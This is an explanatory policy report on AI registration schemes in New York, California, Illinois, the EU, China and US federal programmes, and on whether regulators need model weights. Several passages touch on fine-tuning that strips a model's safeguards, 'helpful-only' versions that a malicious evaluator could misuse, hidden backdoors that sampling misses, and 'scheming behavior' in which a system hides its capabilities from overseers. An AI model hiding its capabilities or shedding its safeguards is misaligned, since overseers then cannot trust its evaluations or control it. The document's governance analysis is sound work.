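# Registering and verifying AI developers and their models: must they hand over the weights?

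## What is a registration scheme, and what does handing over weights mean?

A registration scheme is an official list of AI developers, their models, or both, on which a government records facts about each entry. Recent schemes mainly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and the few companies that train them. People who design these schemes disagree about what developers should have to provide to register. The requirements range from little more than a name and address in the mildest version to a working copy of the developer's model, which the most demanding version would require from every developer.

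### The national registry proposed in 2023

Four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that governments should begin by finding out who was training the largest models. At the time, governments knew only what the companies had chosen to tell them. The proposal is now dated, and GPT-4 stopped being a sensible yardstick long ago, but the proposal is still a useful first example because it is so simple.

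Developers of models slightly above GPT-4's level would have had to register. They would have given a secure government office confidential descriptions of the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but not the model itself or the data files. Inadequate or deceptive disclosure would have led to penalties, at minimum removal from the register. Deploying an unregistered model or using its services would also have been illegal, so customers would have had a reason to ask for proof of registration.

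Hadfield and colleagues compared their proposed registry of AI models to the way governments register corporations, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The draft EU AI Act of the time would have put details of such models in a public database, but they preferred to keep the details confidential to protect trade secrets. A weakness of the proposal is that developers would describe their own training data. It set penalties for false descriptions but didn't explain how the registry would detect them.

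A year later, *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which Hadfield also co-wrote, set out a longer design. Developers would register a model before deploying it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. In addition to the facts on the earlier list, they would report the computing power used in training, where the data came from, an outline of the model's design, the security around it, and the results of their own tests. This list doesn't include a copy of the model either.

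### Registration, reporting, verification and licensing

All of this is registration, which means entering a developer or a model on an official list with stated facts about it. Reporting comes afterwards, when the developer sends further facts on a schedule, as in the twice-yearly update, or after an incident. The overseer still needs verification to find out whether the facts are true. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, and gives the example of a figure for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a register, it matters most that the developer does not wholly control the confirming evidence.

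Licensing is a different power, which McKernon and colleagues describe as deciding who may engage in an activity before a product reaches the market, and being able to remove the product if it falls short. They kept licences out of their registry because AI safety tests and standards were too immature in 2024 for anyone to know what enforcing them would do.

The boundary between registration and licensing is less firm than these definitions suggest. The 2023 proposal would have made it unlawful for anyone to use a model whose developer had been struck off the register, which for the developer is much like losing a licence. The difference is that a developer can register by truthfully disclosing certain facts, without having to meet a safety standard.

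Testing can also move towards licensing. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the US order of June 2026 lets companies give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models but gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. By October, Conner (2026) described a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, under a framework that the administration had not published.

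A scheme must also settle what it registers. Registering a developer gives the government a party to contact or sue. McKernon and colleagues point out that registration in company law identifies an agent who can accept legal papers. New York State's new register lists developers. Registering a model ties the recorded information to a particular system, but it requires more entries because one company may have several models and revise each of them. McKernon and colleagues would let developers group models into families and keep full details only for the most capable models in each family.

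The choice matters for any requirement to hand over a copy of the weights. Each copy is of a single version and starts to go out of date with the next round of training, so a scheme would have to require new copies repeatedly to keep a current one.

### What the weights are, and what a copy allows

A modern AI model is a very long calculation. Its inputs, such as words turned into numbers, pass through many layers of multiplication and addition. The model weights are the numbers that govern those steps. Training starts with roughly random weights and adjusts them, using an enormous amount of text and other data, until the outputs are good. The research organisation RAND (2024) describes the weights as the culmination of everything that goes into training, including the data, the computing power and the improvements in method.

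The weights, together with the code that runs them, are therefore the working model, whereas a document such as a safety report only gives information about it. RAND lists only two other things that a holder would need. One is hardware to run the model, at a cost that RAND estimated in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of text that together make about 750 words). The other is the architecture, the layout of the calculation, which a holder might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Training the same model from scratch costs far more. RAND cites $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

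Whoever holds the weights can alter the model as well as run it. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, explains that a developer's monitoring no longer matters once somebody else runs the model independently. Fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples, can also remove the restraints that the developer trained in. An honest overseer may want to remove them to see what the model can do without them, and a thief would want to remove them too.

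The file is large, though not unmanageably so. Take a model with one trillion weights, each occupying two bytes:

- 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes
- 2 trillion bytes × 8 = 16 trillion bits
- 16 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

A link of 1 gigabit per second, running at full speed, would move the whole model in an afternoon. RAND says the large size of frontier models helps defenders, because it makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Size helps less if the developer has to send out a copy anyway, because the file's security then also depends on the recipient.

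Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that defenders have another advantage, which is that a company can centralise its weights on secured servers, while the know-how behind them is scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Giving a second party a copy of the weights loses part of that advantage. They also note that weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations that produced them, so a copy may reveal trade secrets that no registration form mentions. A copy is also hard to take back. RAND found at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

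Most of these dangers come from possession, meaning that somebody other than the developer has the file. Access is the ability to use or examine the model, which doesn't require having the file. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access by depth. With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator see all of the model's internal activity and retrain the model in custom ways. A developer can provide even white-box access through a controlled interface or at its own premises, so that the weights never leave its servers.

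The separation is imperfect. Charnock and colleagues warn that those probabilities can reveal the model's size and details of its architecture, and that white-box access might let an evaluator reconstruct parts of the model or even its weights. But unlike someone who already has the file, the evaluator would have to do this deliberately, on systems where the developer can log every operation.

### The conditions of entry

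In rough order of intrusiveness, a scheme could make any of these a condition of entry:

| Condition | What the developer provides | What leaves its control |
|---|---|---|
| Identity statement | Its name, a responsible contact, perhaps the names of its models | Very little, and much of it already public |
| Documents | Descriptions of size, data, training, tests and security | Confidential information, which could leak from the register |
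| Query access | A connection for sending inputs and seeing outputs | The outputs, and what testers learn from them |
| Attestation | A statement with a signature, an auditor or a technical proof behind it | The statement and whatever it discloses |
| On-site inspection | White-box access, or access to records and staff, on its own systems | What the inspectors learn; the weights stay |
| Deposit | A copy, usually encrypted, for a third party to hold in escrow | The file, and the decision to release it once the set conditions are met |
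| Surrender | A usable copy for the overseer | Any say over how the overseer runs, alters or guards the model |

The order is only rough, because each condition comes in stronger and weaker forms. Query access to a product already on sale gives away almost nothing. But developers can also offer evaluators a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use it to help with a cyberattack.

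Attestations vary even more. OpenAI once gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This required less of OpenAI than query access would have, but METR had to trust that OpenAI was telling the truth. At the other extreme, Brundage and colleagues describe hardware attestation, in which computing equipment produces cryptographically signed evidence of its identity, configuration and operating state. A dishonest company would find that much harder to fake.

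On-site inspection can also provide information that surrendering the weights does not. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, none of which is in the weights. An overseer with a perfect copy of the model and no right to enter the building could still know very little about how the company made it or who inside the company can use it. The more intrusive measures in the table therefore don't always provide more information, and a scheme that requires surrender may still need inspection.

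Deposit and surrender differ in who can open the file, and when. If the third party holds the encrypted copy and somebody else holds the key, nobody outside the company can run the model until the release conditions allow the two to be combined. If the third party holds both, the developer has in effect surrendered its weights, because only the third party's promise stops it from opening the file.

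### A duty on entry and a power to ask later

Schemes can also differ in when developers must hand over material. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme under the Secretary of Energy. Section 4, as reproduced on congress.wiki, would oblige developers of the systems it covers to take part and to provide "on request" the materials the programme needs, which may include the weights, the underlying code and the training data. On that wording, a developer could join while keeping its weights on its own servers, and would have to hand them over only if the Secretary asked.

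Requiring developers to hand over weights when they register is a heavier demand than letting the overseer request them later. The overseer has to safeguard a copy of every registered model from the first day, including models it has no questions about. If it can only request weights later, copies are made only when someone has a reason to want one. Companies that fear handing over their weights may not find this very comforting, since they register knowing that the request could come at any time.

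Even with this power, the overseer may eventually receive a file that is not the model the developer registered. If the developer filed a commitment (a short digital fingerprint of the weights) at registration, the overseer could check the file against it.

### What the scheme is for

Whether any of these conditions is worth its drawbacks depends on the aim. A government may want to know who is building what, test developers' claims, preserve evidence, or be able to intervene when something goes wrong. These aims call for conditions from different rows of the table.

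A registration scheme needs identity statements and documents to establish who builds what. The weights add little here, and demanding them doesn't reveal models that nobody has declared. Confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system and training run is what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem.

Whether an overseer needs the weights to verify a developer's claim depends on the claim. An overseer can check roughly whether a model refuses dangerous requests by sending it some. But Charnock and colleagues caution that sampling cannot cover the vast range of possible inputs and has proved unreliable for finding hidden backdoors, so some claims call for white-box access. The weights are poor evidence for a claim about training compute. The file shows how many parameters the model has but not how much data the model processed during training, so inspectors would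 need the company's logs.

Preserving evidence is the purpose that comes closest to requiring a stored copy of the weights. After an accident, investigators will want the version of the model that caused it, and by then the developer may have changed or deleted that version. The developer couldn't change or delete a deposited copy. A legal duty to keep the weights, with a fingerprint of them on the register, might work nearly as well, unless the developer destroys the file and accepts the penalty.

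Holding a copy of the weights does little to help a government intervene, because the developer keeps the original and can go on serving customers with it until a legal order or a technical control stops it. Hadfield and colleagues relied on removal from the register and a ban on using unregistered models, and neither requires the overseer to hold the weights. A copy would help mainly if the government wanted to run the model itself, for instance to prepare defences against it when the developer would not cooperate.

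## What do existing and proposed schemes ask for?

New York, California, Illinois, the European Union and China all have laws that require AI developers to register or report, but none requires a developer to hand over its weights in order to register. Where the US state laws mention weights, they mainly require developers to protect them. A bill that two US senators introduced in 2025 comes closest to requiring developers to hand over weights. It would let officials demand a model's weights and would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for refusing.

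The registration forms are mostly short. The schemes differ much more in what officials may ask for afterwards and in what happens to a developer that refuses.

### New York's register

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a renegotiated version on 27 March 2026. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), the renegotiation gave New York the same two thresholds as California. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers have to register.

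The duty to register is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate (2026) publishes as *Large frontier developer disclosure*. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must identify:

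- the company, and every name under which it does business
- its main place of business and each of its offices in the state
- its owners, which for a private company means everyone with a stake of 5 per cent or more, now or in the past five years, and for a publicly traded company only holders of 50 per cent or more
- a main contact for official inquiries and two substitutes

The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the reported facts change materially. The regulator must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

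A developer could supply all of these items without naming or describing a model. This is the identity statement from the mild end of the range of entry conditions, with an unusual emphasis on who owns the company. Section 1428 also has a looser clause requiring the statement to include "all the information required by the office". The office could presumably use that clause to ask for the names of models or the computing power behind them. Using it to demand the weights would be much harder, because a statement about a company's identity and owners would not normally include a working copy of its product, and a developer would probably challenge the demand in court.

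Failing to file or leaving false information uncorrected costs a company $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing. Over a year that comes to $365,000, or about 0.07 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that has to register. The total may be larger, because the state's attorney general can also sue a large developer that fails to transmit a document the Act requires, for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A disclosure statement looks like such a document, but the courts haven't had a chance to rule on this. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that don't register.

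The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services, administers the Act. It does not have to publish the list of registrants until 1 January 2027, when section 1428 takes effect.

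### What New York learns after registration

Most of the useful information comes in later reports. According to a late-November guide in the National Law Review (2026), large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Every quarter they must also send DIGIT a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The current deadline is 30 days after the quarter ends.

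Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. When they deploy a new model, they must publish a short transparency report on matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They don't have to register, however, so DIGIT may first learn that a company exists from an incident report.

The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer's framework to describe in detail the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The Act doesn't set a minimum level of protection. Each developer writes and publishes its own standard, and faces penalties if it fails to keep to it.

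The other mention is in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would have nothing to report under that clause if nobody had been harmed yet. This is a strange gap in a law about catastrophic risk, because a government most needs to hear about a theft before the thief uses the copy.

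The Act also does little to preserve evidence. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The Act's transparency and reporting sections do not similarly require developers to keep the weights of retired models.

It is illegal for a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. DIGIT reviews the incident reports that developers send, but the Act's reporting and registration sections don't empower it to run a developer's model or enter the developer's offices.

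Hochul has tried to fill some of this gap with a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 scientists will help test advanced systems. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word", she said. But Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) notes that the centre can study only what the companies disclose publicly. New York will still rely on companies' own accounts of their unreleased models.

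### California and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and has no register. Developers above the same thresholds must publish frameworks and transparency reports. They must also report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, compared with the 72 hours New York will allow. The law also treats weights as something to protect, and requires a large developer's framework to cover its security for unreleased weights. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation.

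A state can require reporting without first making developers register, as SB 53 does. New York's register adds a ban on operating without a filing, a list of owners and a contact person. This is convenient for officials, but companies with half a billion dollars in revenue are usually easy to find without a register.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument, since a law that had prescribed particular safety tests in 2023 would have been out of date within a year or two. But a company can publish an inaccurate account of what it does. California relies partly on protections for whistleblowers, who can tell the state when a company's practice departs from its published account, but this depends on employees being willing to come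 forward.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. A summary in the National Law Review (2026) describes a register nearly identical to New York's. From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file their corporate identity, Illinois locations, certain ownership details and regulatory contacts. The penalty for a missing or false filing is $1,000 a day.

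From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to judge whether it substantially complies with the Act and to assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. During 2027, therefore, Illinois will have a register but will not require an independent check of its entries.

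The framework the auditor will examine must include protections for unreleased weights. To check those protections, an auditor needs the company's access logs and some time with its security staff, but not a copy of the weights.

### The European Union's reserve powers

The EU's AI Act sets up two separate registers. One is a database of "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in areas such as hiring or education where mistakes can damage people's rights. Convergence Analysis (2024), a research organisation that reviewed the rules before the Act became law, described this database as fairly lightweight and useful mainly as a contact directory. The other register covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's category for the most capable models.

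A model's entry on the second list starts with a notification from its provider. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have the relevant capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The notification must include the information that shows the condition is met, and the provider may argue that its model is an exception. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model. It must publish the list, subject to the protection of trade secrets. Because the EU lists models rather than companies, as New York does, a provider with several large models must notify the Commission of each one.

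The Commission can then ask for more, in stages. Article 91 lets it request the technical documentation that providers have to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance. The provider writes this documentation itself, and it covers the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and the computing power used to train it.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model directly when the information from the earlier requests isn't enough to assess compliance, or when it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. It may appoint independent experts to do the work. The Commission may request access to the model through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API, or application programming interface, is a connection through which one program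 sends requests to another, so ordinary API access is query access.

Article 92 names source code but not weights among the "further" means of access, though its wording is broad enough to support a request for white-box access to the weights. It gives much weaker support to a demand to keep a copy, because the power it grants is to obtain access. A provider that let evaluators examine the weights on its own servers could reasonably claim to have given that access. If the Commission insisted on having the file, it would have to explain why access on the provider's systems was not an appropriate technical means.

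The Act is more explicit about those high-risk systems that need approval from an outside assessment body before sale. Annex VII entitles that body to access the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", but only after it has exhausted all other reasonable means of checking and has made a reasoned request. Parameters here include the weights. The EU's legislators evidently regarded access to them as a last resort, even for an assessor whose job is to approve the product. Again, the Act provides for access and does not mention a copy.

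Article 78 of the Act allows officials to collect only data that is strictly necessary, and requires them to secure it and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. If the Commission ever obtained a copy of a model, these rules would be the starting point for deciding how long it could keep the copy.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores a request for information, gives misleading answers or denies access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A New York fine for failing to register would take more than 1,600 years to reach that sum, taking euros and dollars as roughly equal. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw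 a model.

### China's filing system

China's registry is older than the others and began with a different concern, the influence of algorithms on the public. The country's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see on services such as TikTok, created a registry for algorithms with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization". According to Convergence Analysis, providers had to file their name, the area of application and a self-assessment within 10 days of publication. The government later extended the registry to software that generates synthetic media, and then to generative AI.

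Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, extends this regime to generative AI. Providers whose services have those public-opinion properties must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The Measures cover services to the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company that develops a model and keeps it in-house, however capable the model is, whereas New York's ban also covers developing a frontier model.

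The standard for the security assessment gives a good idea of what Chinese officials want to know. In a 2024 technical document, the national cybersecurity standards committee told providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering its list of risks, many of which are political. In a sample of answers, at least 90 per cent had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it ought not to answer. Providers also had to sample their training data for illegal or harmful content. These checks require access to the data and the model's outputs, but not to the weights.

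Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires a provider under inspection to explain the source, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithm works. The provider must also give "necessary" technical and data support, and inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. The article doesn't mention weights, but the duty to support an inspection is vague enough that a determined regulator could try to include them. A provider that refuses to correct a violation may have to suspend its service, which is probably a worse threat than a fine for a consumer company.

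Convergence Analysis judged that the registry served primarily to align algorithms with the Chinese Communist Party's political and social agendas. That helps explain why the weights matter so little for the registry. A regulator who mainly wants to know what a chatbot will tell the public can find out by asking it questions. Asking questions would be a less convincing way to show that a model has no hidden capabilities, which are closer to what American and European regulators worry about.

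### Federal testing in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the American federal government something close to a register. It required companies to report continually on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a level that no model had then reached. According to Convergence Analysis, the reports had to cover planned and current training, the results of adversarial tests, who owned and possessed the weights, and how the weights were protected.

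Under the order, officials would have learned who held copies of the weights without holding a copy themselves. Such a requirement is useful for a register concerned with theft, and none of the state laws has a direct equivalent. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The federal government now relies on agreements with developers. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Staff from other parts of the government may take part in the evaluations.

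This is much deeper access than New York's law will give its regulator, which can fine a developer for a missing form but has no express power to test an unreleased model. Companies grant CAISI this access voluntarily, and it has tested dozens of models even though it can't fine anyone. On this evidence, a scheme can test frontier models seriously without a legal power to take weights, at least while developers want good relations with the government. But a company that can agree to testing can also withdraw, perhaps over the model that officials most want to see.

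CAISI's announcement doesn't specify whether "providing" a model means sending a copy or giving remote access to it. It does say that the agreements support testing in classified environments. Networks that handle classified material are normally cut off from the public internet, so testing a model on one would require either a copy inside the network or a secure, developer-approved installation. Some government testers may therefore already hold temporary copies, by agreement and for a particular job, though the announcement doesn't confirm this.

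Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, sets up a second voluntary arrangement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. Government agencies build a classified benchmark of a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, helps set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. Participating developers are asked to make those "covered frontier models" available to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", organisations that get early access.

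Because the threshold is classified, a developer cannot tell from public documents whether its model is covered. The article criticises having the same official set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres already doing classified work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while the agencies keep the final decision. This would take longer, but the centres have the cleared staff and secure buildings the work needs. Those would also be useful if the government ever took custody of a model, though the proposal is about judging models, not storing them.

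The government did not publish the detailed framework under the order, so the public can't tell whether making a model "available" ever involves handing over the weights. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had finished the framework and would discuss it with companies the next day. The White House official who confirmed this gave no details of its contents. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had disclosed neither the document nor its testing metrics, and hadn't said when companies would start using it. In October, Conner still described the framework as unpublished.

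### The Senate bill that would reach the weights

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would replace this voluntary system with a mandatory one. It would apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system for use in commerce, if the system is trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would cover developers as soon as they take steps to start the training run. The bill has no revenue threshold, so it would include a small company with one very large model.

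Under the U.S. Senate text, the Energy Department's evaluation programme could request a model's weights, code and training data, as well as the software that runs the system and detailed information about its training and architecture. Together these materials would reveal a good deal about how to build the model's successor.

Two provisions would enforce the request. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and deployment is defined to include open-source release. Any violation would also bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The fine would apply to refusing a request, not only to unlawful deployment, so a developer couldn't avoid it by keeping the model off the market. Refusing for a year would cost at least $365 million, a thousand times what New York would charge for failing to file for a year. For a company at New York's revenue threshold of $500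 million, that is 73 per cent of a year's revenue.

Still, a developer can join the programme without handing over its weights, because it must provide them only if the Secretary of Energy asks. The Secretary may also ask only for materials "necessary to carry out the program", and what that covers is open to argument. One of the programme's tasks is to try to defeat a model's safeguards with techniques at least as good as those of real attackers, and testers can do much of that by sending the model inputs. Another is to gather evidence on "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as a system deceiving its designers or operators, for instance by hiding its true capabilities. The case for white-box access is much stronger there, because a system that hides what it can do might hide it from testers too.

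Even then, the programme would need access, and the bill refers to *providing* the weights, which most naturally means that the developer sends them. The Secretary could accept an inspection at the developer's premises instead, but that would be the Secretary's choice.

Supporters of the bill can argue that inspectors' powers normally work this way: officials rarely use their strongest power, but having it makes people more willing to agree to something milder. A developer facing a penalty of $1 million a day has a strong reason to offer good access on its own servers before anyone asks for the weights. A reserve power would also help when a company stops cooperating, which is the case voluntary testing handles worst.

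The bill's weakness is that it doesn't specify how the Energy Department must store a copy of the weights, who may use it, or when the department must return or delete it. The programme may offer "classified" testing, which implies some security, but the bill leaves the details to the department. New York's law, by contrast, expressly requires DIGIT to restrict and protect mere summaries of risk assessments. It is odd that a bill that could gather the weights of every leading American model in one department has fewer rules for protecting them.

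The programme would also have to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, "including potential nationalization". These would only be proposals, and Congress would have to act on them, but a company may not regard a request for its weights as a routine test if it comes from the office drafting plans to nationalise the industry. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and the bill doesn't specify what would happen to any copies of the weights then.

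None of this is law. The senators introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. It was still a proposal in February 2026 and will expire if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who must enter or report | What they provide | Who may check | Cost of refusal | Are the weights required? |
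|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers register; smaller ones also report | Identity, offices, owners, contacts; then frameworks, risk summaries and incident reports | DIGIT reviews reports; a university centre tests what is public | $1,000 a day for not filing; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for other failures | No; large developers must describe how they protect them |
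| California, SB 53 (in force) | No register; frontier developers report | Frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports | State officials, with help from whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation | No; same duty to describe protection |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers register | Much the same as New York, plus annual audits from 2028 | Independent auditors from 2028 | $1,000 a day for not filing; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for other failures | No; same duty to describe protection, from 2028 |
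| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (in force) | Providers of models with systemic risk | A notification for each model; documents and answers on request | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal of the model | Not for entry; the power to request access could extend to examining them |
| China, generative AI filing (in force) | Providers of public services that can influence opinion | An algorithm filing and a security assessment | Government inspectors | Correction orders and possible suspension of the service | Not for entry; a vague duty of technical support on inspection |
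| US executive order of 2023 (rescinded) | Companies training models above 10²⁶ operations | Training plans, test results, security measures | Federal officials received the reports | No longer applies | No; companies had to report who possessed them |
| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Companies that sign | Models for testing, often with fewer safeguards | CAISI and other government evaluators | No legal penalty | Public terms don't specify a copy |
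| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Participating developers of models above a classified threshold | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | National security agencies | No legal power to block a launch | Unknown; framework unpublished as of October 2026 |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | Developers of systems above 10²⁶ operations | Participation, plus materials on request | The Department of Energy and outside assessors | At least $1 million a day and a ban on deployment | On request, if necessary for the programme |

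## Who should register, what should they report, and how would missing entries be found?

New York will list companies, while the European Union lists models. A government that also wants the weights must still decide who has to register, what they must report and when, and how to find developers that never file. Demanding weights doesn't help find those developers, because a developer that is hiding a model won't hand it over.

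### Listing models or listing companies

McKernon and colleagues want the register to have an entry for every sufficiently powerful model, because later rules may apply only to certain models. If a government decided that any model with advanced biological abilities needs stronger security, officials could look up which models the rule covers. After an accident, they could connect the incident report to a specific model and to what its developer filed about it.

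Their example criteria, from 2024, would require an entry for a model that meets any one of four conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- the training data came to at least 10¹⁴ tokens
- at least 10¹² parameters (mainly weights) are active while it runs
- training took at least 10²³ operations, and the model either learned mainly from data about a high-risk field, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has shown that it makes dangerous work in that field easier

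Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover companies instead. Their illustrative rule would apply to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare frontier AI with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

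Some dangers don't come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent both. Models can also be dangerous in combination, even when none would look especially alarming in its own registry entry. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a very capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it.

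A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be easy to spot when only five to ten American firms work at the frontier.

Their reply on small developers is weaker. They concede that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they don't claim to have a good answer. The problem may arise quite early in specialised fields. A modern AI chip might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so 10²³ operations would take about 70,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $140,000 at $2 an hour. A small laboratory could train a biology model of that size every month and still spend far less than $1 billion, though McKernon and colleagues' fourth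 condition would cover it.

The two approaches can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a rule under which training one model above 10²⁶ operations would bring all of a company's risky activities under regulation. New York's final law similarly combines computing and revenue thresholds. Revenue is a questionable choice because a start-up that has raised several billion dollars but sells nothing yet would not have to register in New York. A spending threshold would include it.

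It seems best to require the company to register and list its models under the names and groupings it already uses. Officials can then hold the company responsible even when its models change every few months, and can trace an incident to a particular system. A separate rule for dangerous specialised models would have to cover small laboratories.

### Thresholds in computing power

Most schemes use training compute to decide who is covered. Developers can work it out fairly easily from their hardware and the length of the training run, and it is a rough guide to how capable the model will be. They can also estimate it before they start:

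training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

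- 100 billion × 20 trillion = 2 × 10²⁴
- 6 × 2 × 10²⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, usually written as 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This model is just above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well below the American threshold of 10²⁶. Its developer could therefore have duties in the EU but none in New York.

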